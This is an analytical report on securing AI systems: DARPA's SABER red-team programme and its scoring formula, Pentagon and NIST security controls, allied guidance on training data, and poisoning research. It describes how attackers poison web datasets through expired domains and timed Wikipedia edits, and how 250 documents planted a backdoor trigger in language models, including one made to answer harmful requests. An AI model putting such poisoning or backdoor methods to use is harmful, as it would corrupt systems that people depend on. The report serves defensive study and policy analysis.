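*R* = 1 / (*w*<sub>P</sub>·*P* + *w*<sub>T</sub>·*T* + *w*<sub>C</sub>·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, which DARPA converts to a scale from 0 to 1 after the baseline experiment. The three weights set how much each quantity matters and add up to one. A damaging, quick and cheap attack makes all three quantities small, so *R* is large.

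Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 to 4 metres a second, so that *P* = 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then

*R* = 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2

If this were the baseline, and time and cost stayed the same, the red team would have to slow the vehicle as follows to meet DARPA's targets:

| Experiment | Target | *R* | Speed under attack (m/s) |
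|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | 2.22 | 4.0 |
| Month 3 | 10% higher | 2.44 | 3.2 |
| Month 6 | 20% higher | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Month 9 | 40% higher | 3.11 | 1.4 |

The team could also reach the last target by cutting both time and cost by a little more than half, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be a real advance for an attacker, but a different one from stopping the vehicle. A 40% rise in *R* does not by itself show which of the two happened.

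The formula gives odd results at the extremes. With the same weights, doing nothing scores 2.0, because *P* is 1 and both time and cost are zero. An attack that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money also scores 2.0. Slowing the vehicle to 6 metres a second at medium time and cost scores 1.8, which is worse than doing nothing.

Rankings depend on the weights too. Compare the attack in the example with a cheap one that reduces speed only to 7 metres a second but has *T* = *C* = 0.1. The cheap attack wins under the weights above, by 2.5 to 2.2. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and time and cost have 0.1 each, the more damaging attack wins by 2.4 to 1.7. Either set of weights can be reasonable, since an army planning one decisive strike and a militia with little money would value different things. DARPA may change the weights between the two exercises, and it sets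 the scales for time and cost separately in each, so scores from the ground vehicle and the drone will not be comparable.

DARPA says it wants the metric *R* to show a range of trade-offs, not a single best attack. The separate values of *P*, *T* and *C* would be more informative about those trade-offs than the total.

In his slides, Bastian goes further and calls 1/*R* "a proxy measure for operational security risk". This seems backwards, because 1/*R* falls as attacks improve. In the example, it drops from 0.45 at the baseline to 0.32 once the red team has met its final target. *R* itself would rise as attacks improve, but it would still omit how likely an enemy is to try the attack.

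The slides appear to contain another error. They use the drone's mission success rate as its normal measure but its mission failure rate as its measure under attack. If a drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 20% under attack, dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate gives *P* = 0.25, which correctly indicates heavy damage. Dividing the 80% failure rate under attack by the 80% normal success rate gives *P* = 1, the value for an attack with no effect. A stronger attack that left the drone with 10% success would give *P* = 1.125, which is outside the permitted range, and would lower the red team's score. The definition in DARPA's call avoids this problem by using the same measure of performance in both halves of the ratio.

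Average speed is also an imperfect measure for the ground vehicle. One bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, but DARPA's reply did not confirm this. RACER's software drives more cautiously and adjusts its speed when it meets something unusual, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. If SABER's vehicle behaves the same way, a drop in speed will show that an attack has confused it. But an attack that made it classify a ditch as flat ground might not slow it until it crashed.

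The same article reports that RACER's developers can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, whereas earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. Fast retraining would help owners recover from an attack. It could also give an attacker more chances to insert bad data and leave owners less time to check each batch.

*R* has no term for stealth either, but DARPA told bidders that it would experiment with how noticeable the attacks are. This matters because, according to the RAND team, defenders can retrain against an attack once they have seen it.

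### Contracts and results so far

Three contracts are public. SAM Daily (2026), which republishes US government contract notices, lists a $3,888,370 DARPA award to the defence company BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) shows a contract worth up to $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin, running from the same day to 31 January 2028, and lists 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attack techniques and field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. Together the contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million.

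DARPA is paying for ways to attack AI-enabled systems, but some public descriptions make the work sound more defensive than it is. Kitware's announcement mentions techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks", and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives a similar impression in its headline. DARPA told bidders that making the owners' systems more robust was outside the programme, although the red team would share feedback with the owners. It also confirmed that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope", so the toolkit could be used as a weapon as well as for testing.

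DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, about three months before these contracts began. If the 24 months run from February 2026, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August and November 2026 and in February 2027. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the red team should already have attacked the ground vehicle three times, but there is no public confirmation that any experiment took place. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the programme's aims but gives no findings.

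This silence is weak evidence about how the attacks went. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA would have reason to keep quiet if the attacks failed, because an enemy would learn which methods to avoid, and even more reason if they succeeded.

### What the exercises could prove

A single successful attack can prove that a weakness exists. If the red team gets into the vehicle's data store without help, poisons the model and leaves the vehicle stranded, it will have shown that the attack works outside the laboratory. Such a demonstration may also persuade officials to act. *AI Integrity* credits the findings of an earlier government exercise with prompting the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

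A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose the team tries one attack 20 times and it never works. If the true success rate were 14%, 20 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the team could rule out only rates above roughly 14%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take about 60 straight failures. Both figures apply only to the attack tested. They also assume independent trials, but runs in the same week, weather and terrain are not fully independent.

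A rising score will not fully confirm SABER's hypothesis either. The hypothesis compares a red team with the new tools to one without them, but DARPA plans to compare the same red team at the start and at the end. By month 9 the team will have spent three earlier weeks with the vehicle and would probably do better even with its old tools. DARPA could separate the effect of the tools from that of experience by having the team repeat some of its month 1 attacks in the last experiment, or by giving the old tools to a second team with the same experience.

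Two systems are also a narrow basis for judging others. Bastian's slides suggest that methods that work on both the vehicle and the drone should apply to new battlefield systems, because the two cover a variety of conditions. They differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attacker can reach them. A method that works on both would be a good candidate for wider use, but if it works on only one, DARPA will not know which of the five differences was responsible.

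For these reasons, the red-team process may prove more valuable than any score. DARPA wants other bodies to take it over, including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office. The test office's staffing will limit how many systems it can examine. Bastian's long-term goal is a software agent that takes a description of an AI-enabled system and recommends which attacks to try. This could make it practical to retest a system after every retraining, which may remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones. The system's owners would still have to choose the safeguards themselves, with help from the Pentagon's guide and NIST's control overlays.

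## The Pentagon's guide and NIST's overlays: matching attacks to security controls

US agencies choose most of their safeguards from one catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which contains more than 1,000 security controls. It covers computer systems of every kind, so someone has to work out which controls matter for an AI model, such as one that tells tanks from trucks. The Pentagon published advice on this in 2024 and revised it in July 2025. NIST is preparing its own advice for civilian agencies but had not finished it by late 2026. Both sets of advice concentrate on attackers who need access to a computer, such as someone who tampers with stored training data. They help much less against physical attacks, such as painting a vehicle so that the model misidentifies it.

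### The Risk Management Framework

A US law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, requires federal agencies to protect their information systems. NIST developed the Risk Management Framework as a process for doing so, and Pentagon policy forbids a system to operate until an authorising official has approved it. The framework has seven steps, which for the surveillance drone might look like this:

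1. Prepare. The drone's owners name the people responsible, decide how much risk they will tolerate and trace the information the drone will handle, from raw images to finished labels.
2. Categorise. They judge how much harm would follow if the information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. A false label could lead to a strike on an ambulance, so the drone would probably need a high rating for integrity.
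3. Select. The ratings determine a baseline of controls. The owners can adjust it, but they must record each departure in the system's security plan.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and collect proof, such as scan results and written access rules.
5. Assess. An assessor examines the proof, interviews staff and checks that the system matches its documents.
6. Authorise. The authorising official decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.
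7. Monitor. The owners track changes to the system and its threats, and a cybersecurity team reviews the controls at least once a year.

The authorising official is a senior government leader, often a general or a civilian of similar rank. Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. An approval, called an authorisation to operate, lasts up to three years.

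These officials have little time for each system. According to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Most military systems have a baseline of several hundred controls. Officials therefore approve a familiar-looking file more easily, regardless of how secure the system is. They also have reason to be cautious, because a breach can damage them and nobody holds them accountable for a delay.

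A system can inherit controls from an approved platform that already provides logins, encryption and logging. Carroll reports that software built for such a platform can automatically satisfy more than 80% of its required controls. Those controls may cover a much smaller share of the risk from an attack on AI. The drone's model, for example, would inherit protection for the servers that store it, but no check on what it had learned.

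### Reviewing the model separately from its computers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) fits AI into this process by dividing each system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the hardware, storage, networks and services that host the model, which consists of an algorithm and its data. The infrastructure, whether it is a server, a cloud service or a weapon, goes through all seven steps and needs an authorisation to operate, but the model does not need its own.

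Instead, the model goes through "Assess Only", the Pentagon's shorter review for components that are not complete systems. A cybersecurity team assesses the model and adds the results to the security file of the system that will host it. The file should show where the model came from, how its developers trained and changed it, and what scans and tests found. It should also include a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components. An assessor reviews the combined file before it goes to the authorising official. The main change in the 2025 revision was to add controls for this review.

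Adding a new model to an approved system does not normally require a new authorisation, which suits a drone whose engineers often retrain its model. If they retrained it every three months, a three-year authorisation would cover twelve versions. The official would have seen evidence about only the first when signing, and the other eleven would depend on Assess Only.

The official can insist on a new decision, and the Department of Defense advises one if the risk has changed, but someone has to notice the change first. Carroll describes a hypothetical manager seeking approval for a swarm of AI-enabled drones. The rules require the manager to report "significant" software updates but don't precisely define "significant". The manager can guess that an update is minor and install it, or ask and wait months for an answer.

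The guide lists seven groups who share the work of securing a model during development: data scientists and engineers, privacy officers, cybersecurity teams, the owners of the project and its data, AI developers, lawyers, and end users together with the people the data describes. It mentions poisoning only among the duties of the cybersecurity team, which sets access rules and encrypts datasets. Data scientists, who could recognise a tank with the wrong label, prepare the data and protect anything sensitive in it. The department also calls for rigorous testing focused on data, but gives no group the specific job of checking labels. A drone project would benefit from assigning that job explicitly.

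### The tables of threats and controls

Appendix B of the guide has two tables for each of four phases. The first lists threats, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, and the second lists controls and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The counts below include sub-controls, which add detail to a main control.

| Phase | Threats listed | Controls listed | Examples of controls |
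|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 (supply-chain compromise) | 15 | Provenance, supplier reviews |
| Development | 4, including poisoning | About 200 | Least privilege, integrity checks |
| Deployment and use | 23, including evasion and extraction | About 120 | Input validation, backups |
| Monitoring | 3, including floods of junk data | 5 | Trend analysis, vulnerability scans |

Decommissioning has no table, but at that stage the owners must wipe the hardware and destroy the model's weights, data and test results, because an enemy could learn from any of them.

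The tables link controls to phases, not to individual threats, so an engineer worried about poisoning would find it listed as one of four threats beside about 200 controls and sub-controls, with no indication of which ones address it. Thirty-three of those entries are general design principles, such as "reduced complexity" and "secure defaults", which the table applies only to the model. It is hard to see how an assessor would check a neural network with millions of weights for reduced complexity.

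The tables also have odd gaps. Integrity checks appear in the development table but not the deployment table, although the department names data poisoning as a threat to deployed systems. The monitoring table omits system monitoring. The drone's general baseline may require both controls anyway, and the department describes the appendix as a starting point. Still, a team that treated the tables as complete would miss controls the guide recommends elsewhere.

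MITRE's SAFE-AI framework also connects ATLAS threats to controls in the NIST catalogue, but it treats data separately from the model, while the Pentagon's tables place the training set under the model. Separating them seems useful, because the people who can protect a training set are often not the people who build the model.

### Poisoned training data, from threat to decision

Suppose that someone at an outside labelling firm plants the backdoor described earlier, so that the drone mistakes marked tanks for trucks. The department divides poisoning into adding data, altering existing data or labels, and corrupting the learning process or the model. This attack alters labels. Several controls in the guide bear on it:

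| Control | What the drone's team might do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Record who took, supplied and labelled each picture | A dishonest employee at a trusted supplier |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Require the labelling firm to report any compromise | Tampering that the firm has not noticed or wants to hide |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | Have two people approve each change to the dataset | Wrong labels that were there on delivery |
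| SI-7, integrity checks | Take a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it before training | Wrong labels that were there on delivery |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch the training servers for unusual activity | Bad data that arrives through the normal channel |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Have testers try to plant pictures in the store | Any route that the testers do not try |
| CM-2(3), retention of previous configurations | Keep earlier versions of the data and the model | Poison that is already in the oldest copy |

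If the firm delivers pictures with wrong labels, the pictures' fingerprints will still match, so the team depends on the firm to report the problem, which it may not have agreed to do. Carroll cites a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Three of the five weapons programmes the review covered had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when these were awarded.

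Invented numbers show how much the attacker's route matters. Suppose 60% of poisoning attempts come through the labelling firm and 40% through a break-in at the image store. Integrity checks stop 90% of the break-ins but none of the tampering at the firm. Reviews of the firm stop 30% of the tampering there. The share of attempts that succeed is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46

An official who assumed both safeguards worked against every attempt would expect only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% to succeed. The security file would show a tick beside both controls whether or not that assumption was right. About nine in ten successful attacks (0.42 / 0.46) would come through the labelling firm, so paying a second firm to relabel a sample would probably help more than improving the fingerprints.

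Before deployment, the team scans the infrastructure and supporting software. If a scan turns up a high or critical finding, administrators fix it and data scientists retest the model in case the fix has changed its behaviour. But vulnerability scans look for known software flaws, so they would miss a mislabelled tank. A model with a backdoor also passes ordinary accuracy tests, so it could easily reach the authorising official with no problems recorded.

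Suppose a reviewer discovers that staff at the labelling firm shared passwords, so nobody can tell who changed which label. If a second firm relabels a large sample and finds nothing wrong, the official might authorise the drone, or might refuse until the second firm has relabelled everything.

If the mission is too urgent to delay, the official can accept the risk in writing, with a plan of action and milestones that lists each unsolved problem and the deadline for solving it. Under the drone's plan, the second firm might have until 1 March to relabel every picture of a truck. Until then, operators might have to check each truck by eye before anyone relied on the label. When a team has skipped steps or has too little evidence, the department calls for a limited authorisation with conditions.

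A plan with deadlines helps only if somebody enforces them. The official in Carroll's hypothetical case insists on every control being in place at once because they fear the programme will stop working on security once it has approval.

### Limits of the Pentagon's guide

The guide is advisory, although authorisation is mandatory. The armed services and other parts of the Pentagon may meet the underlying requirements in their own way and choose which of the listed controls to apply. Each also sets its own tolerance for risk, so the Army could approve a drone that the Navy had rejected on the same evidence. An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but this requires a written justification and an exception to policy.

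The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department advises their owners to use it when they upgrade a system, where feasible, and during the annual review of controls. An old drone could therefore come under the guide within a year if its owners chose to follow this advice.

A more basic weakness is that the controls recommended against evasion would not stop a detector from mistaking a painted tank for a truck. The deployment table lists evasion, and the recommended response is to secure the operating environment through configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Input validation, also recommended, can reject a corrupted image file but would accept a photograph of the tank because the file is valid.

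The department acknowledges that owners need to test AI in realistic, contested conditions to be sure they have dealt with supply-chain threats, and the same surely applies to evasion. It also states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. That division makes sense for ordinary errors, but a successful evasion attack looks like poor performance, so the official who accepts the security risk may not consider it their responsibility.

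In September 2025, two months after the revision, the Department of War announced that a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the framework around the guide. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the department said the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work.

The change is taking time. A November 2025 policy chart from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, still listed the old framework's governing instruction. In 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that it was overhauling the framework and the approval process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. GovCon Wire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026) reports that the department's security chief, Aaron Bishop, promised reform over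 the following months. Bishop complained that security documents are out of date after six months and wants to replace them with live data from working systems.

Live data would help an official keep up with a drone that gets a new model every three months, but it would be less useful for exposing a backdoor.

### NIST's control overlays for civilian agencies

NIST writes guidelines for federal systems that do not handle national security information. It is preparing control overlays for AI, each of which adapts a standard set of controls to a particular kind of system. It began the project under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

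NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI. The drone's vehicle detector would count as predictive AI, although a military drone falls outside NIST's civilian remit. The overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations they may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The most detailed public document is an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, which NIST (2026) issued in January. Its method has three steps:

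1. Match the attacks and mitigations in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have, on the assumption that it meets NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact.
3. Tailor the controls to the use in question, by recommending settings, changing the wording or adding technical explanation.

Each entry would also give the stage of the model's life when the control applies and the taxonomy's identifier for the relevant attack. In the entry for least privilege, for example, the organisation works out the minimum access that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs. This control is already in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the model's life. The attack identifiers would improve on the Pentagon's tables, because an engineer could start from one kind of poisoning and find the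 controls that address it.

NIST illustrates the overlay with two business uses. In one, a company uses sensor readings to predict when its machines will need maintenance, and updates the model based on the repairs they turn out to need. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen job applications, and updates it after interviews and hires. The employer's model is harder to protect because anyone can submit a CV and so influence what the model learns later. One proposed control, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The maintenance company can apply both restrictions to its sensors, but an employer that accepts applications from the public can restrict only the format.

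The outline proposes about 60 controls and sub-controls, far fewer than the Pentagon's development table, mainly because NIST assumes the ordinary safeguards are already in place. The list includes differential privacy, which is not in the Pentagon's tables, and automatic voltage control, a less obvious choice.

NIST summarises its planned changes for 11 of the controls. It plans to add explanation to all 11 and recommended settings to one, vulnerability scanning, without changing the wording of any requirement. It seems to think the existing controls can also cover AI, though it asked reviewers whether it should add new ones.

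The assumption of moderate impact may understate the harm some systems could do. A model that screens CVs can do serious harm, but an AI system that controls equipment in a hospital or power station could kill people. NIST says it will revisit the assumption in light of comments.

The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to April to June. But when the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document there. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

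NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The volume on AI agents comes last, although many organisations, including the Pentagon, already use them.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a broader document for managers. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework groups the results an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile helps managers decide which results to pursue first, and the overlays would then help engineers choose controls.

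Only one of the profile's three focus areas, "Secure", is about protecting AI systems. "Defend" covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers attacks that criminals or hostile states carry out with AI. A high priority under "Thwart" may therefore have nothing to do with protecting a model.

The preliminary draft rates each result as 1 (high priority), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), and organisations can adjust the ratings to suit their needs and resources. NIST (2026) put this scheme up for discussion in April.

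The profile is also unfinished. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. In late 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". A civilian agency that wants to secure an AI system now has the SP 800-53 catalogue, the NIST taxonomy and two early drafts to work from.

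### Does a completed list make a model harder to attack?

"Compliance does not equal security," Davies said in 2026, and this objection is especially strong for AI. The drone's team could implement every control in the poisoning table and still deploy a model that mistakes marked tanks for trucks. The file would record the team's effort without measuring how often the model is right under attack.

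Carroll uses "compliance theater" to mean completing checklists without identifying the real risks. In the drone-swarm example, an assessor who knows nothing about AI has one or two weeks to review the system. Engineers spend much of that time explaining their work in compliance terms, and they cannot produce some of the documents the assessor wants because these make no sense for a model. The example is hypothetical, but Carroll based it on the experience of officials, programme managers and contractors.

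The reply is that controls give people duties and leave evidence. If a red team finds a backdoor in the drone's model, provenance records will help trace the bad pictures, and a retained earlier version may let the drone fly again. A named official will also have to decide whether to ground it in the meantime. Without those arrangements, the red team's report might change nothing. The controls can also block attacks that require breaking into a server or changing a stored file.

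That reply works better for poisoning and model theft than for evasion, where the security file needs results from attacks on the finished system.

Such results would fit the Pentagon's existing process, since the department wants the model's test results in the file. The process has no pass mark, however, and the department admits that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. An authorising official could set a pass mark for each mission, for example by requiring the drone to keep at least 80% of its normal detection rate against a stated set of patterns and decoys at the heights where it will fly. DARPA's SABER score includes a ratio of this kind.

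Carroll would go further: once a system meets its most critical controls, officials would stop treating the rest as a checklist and have automated AI red teams attack the system continuously. This could find weaknesses that appear between annual reviews. It would also create a store of information about weaknesses that an enemy would want to steal, a danger Carroll acknowledges. Software agents can probe a network or send altered images to a model, but people still have to carry out physical tests, such as taking a painted tank into the field.

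The Pentagon's guide reports no measurements of how far its controls reduce successful attacks. The figures in Carroll's brief cover delays, and they are incomplete. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for standard data on approval times and found none. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey covered 20 projects, with timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects had lost time waiting for login credentials or access to official portals.

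Slow approval can make a system less secure. If engineers retrain a model to resist an attack but approval takes months, the enemy can keep using the same paint. Assess Only could shorten the wait, because a new model does not normally need a new authorisation. But a model poisoned during retraining would get the same short review.

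## Joint government guidance on protecting training data

In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published an information sheet called *AI Data Security*. Its safeguards can detect changes made to a dataset after its owner recorded it, but not problems that were already in the data. Later experiments made this gap look more serious. In one, 250 malicious documents in a dataset of up to 260 billion words and word fragments were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model.

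### Who issued the sheet and what force it has

The US signatories are the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The national cyber security centres of the other three countries also signed. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and they name defence contractors, owners of US national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

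The advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" these groups to review the sheet, and the agencies offer it "as is", without warranty. It can still become binding indirectly, for example if an authorising official refuses to approve a system without the controls it recommends, or a buyer writes them into a contract.

### Supply chain, poisoning and drift

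The agencies divide the risks into three areas. Supply-chain risk comes from data that somebody else collected, labelled or hosted, and a base model trained on bad data can pass the problem on to every model built on it. The agencies' second category, maliciously modified data, covers poisoning but also includes accidental faults such as missing records and duplicates. Data drift occurs when a working system's input stops resembling its training data. A drone's vehicle detector might encounter drift when the enemy introduces a new type of truck.

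The agencies' rule of thumb is that a gradual change suggests drift and an abrupt one suggests an attack, but this is unreliable in both directions. One of their own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be an abrupt change. An enemy could also distort the drone's mission footage a little at a time, and a backdoor causes no decline in performance until its trigger appears.

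### How the safeguards work

Provenance records show where each item came from and what happened to it. For one of the drone's pictures, the record would name the aircraft, the date, the labelling firm and the person who chose the label. The agencies want an append-only record, in which people can add entries but cannot edit old ones. If an engineer saves a cropped copy of a picture, the copy becomes a new entry. When someone finds a bad label, the team can look up everything else the same person labelled.

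A cryptographic hash, which earlier sections called a digital fingerprint, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's entire contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The team stores the hash when a picture arrives, calculates it again before training and discards the picture if the two hashes differ.

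An intruder who can change a picture may also be able to replace the stored hash. To address this, the person responsible for the data uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, the intruder can calculate a new hash but cannot sign it. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. Before every training run, the team should also check the database's certificate, which ties a public key to its owner. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

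These checks are only as trustworthy as the computers that run them, so the agencies recommend zero trust and secure enclaves, isolated areas that protect data while a program uses them. Access controls limit who can change a label. The owner classifies the data by sensitivity before setting these controls. The system's output should generally get the same classification as its input.

Secure deletion protects secrecy more than integrity. Before anyone reuses or scraps a drive, the owner should overwrite it, erase its storage blocks or destroy its decryption key.

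### What a hash detects and what it misses

Suppose the drone's team hashes each picture together with its label when the data arrives, and again before training. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| On delivery | Before training | First hash | Second hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank labelled "tank" | Unchanged | 7f3a | 7f3a | Accepted, correctly |
| Tank labelled "tank" | An intruder has changed the label to "truck" | c21e | 90b4 | Rejected, correctly |
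| Marked tank that the labelling firm called "truck" | Unchanged | 5d08 | 5d08 | Accepted, wrongly |
| Ambulance labelled "ambulance" | An engineer has saved a smaller copy | e6f7 | 13ac | Rejected, though harmless |

The marked tank passes the hash check because its label was already wrong when the hash was calculated. A signature would prove that the firm delivered that exact label, which is useful in a later dispute, but it would not stop the model from learning the error. Somebody has to look at the picture to catch the error before training.

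### The 2023 study of web datasets

Much of the agencies' advice on web data comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates the cost of the attack described earlier, in which someone buys expired web addresses that a dataset lists and replaces the images there. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

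The researchers bought some of these addresses but served no images from them. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model mislabeled a chosen picture as they intended.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A malicious editor can change an article just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the change even if moderators undo it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles this way, if bans and limits on rapid editing did not interfere. They suggested holding each copy back for a while and applying moderators' corrections before release. Extending the wait from five minutes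 to a day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch in time from 50% to 90%.

The team looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-address method on two of the datasets and found none.

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The hashes for one large dataset had previously covered only the addresses and captions, so an attacker could have swapped an image without changing any hash. Checking the images stops this attack but also discards many good images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Website owners had probably just resized or re-saved most of the images that no longer matched. The drone's team can avoid most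 of this loss by keeping its own copies.

Text and images gathered directly from the open web have no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use such data for now.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that the biggest models are the safest from poisoning because they train on the most text. This assumption arose because researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the data that an attacker controlled. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and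 AI.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the other half, all in the two smallest sizes, on either half or double that amount. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

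The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when it used 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no clear protection.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, which undermines the agencies' suggestion to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. In another experiment, training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor, so the order of the data may matter more than the amount.

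Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice, and producing it is a much simpler behaviour than leaking a secret. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team also did not test whether the backdoors planted during pretraining (the first stage of training) would survive post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant).

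### Why inspecting a sample fails

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the largest dataset contains about 260 million documents and roughly one in a million is poisoned. When *p* is the poisoned share of documents, a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

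| Documents in the sample | Chance of at least one poisoned document |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% |
| 3,100,000 | 95% |

One person reading 3.1 million documents at one minute each would need about 26 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, and removing it would leave 249 others. Inspectors who relied on sampling alone would have to read about 60% of the dataset to cut the poisoned documents from 250 to 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiment.

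Finding even one poisoned example helps, because defenders can then search the whole dataset for the same trigger phrase. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards.

Sampling works far better on small datasets. If 250 of the drone's 50,000 pictures had wrong labels, a random check of 600 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the figure of 250 comes from language models, and poisoning an image detector might take more or fewer.

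### Follow-up experiments in 2026

An attacker must first get the poisoned text into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, using simulations so as not to harm real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the quality filters:

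0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

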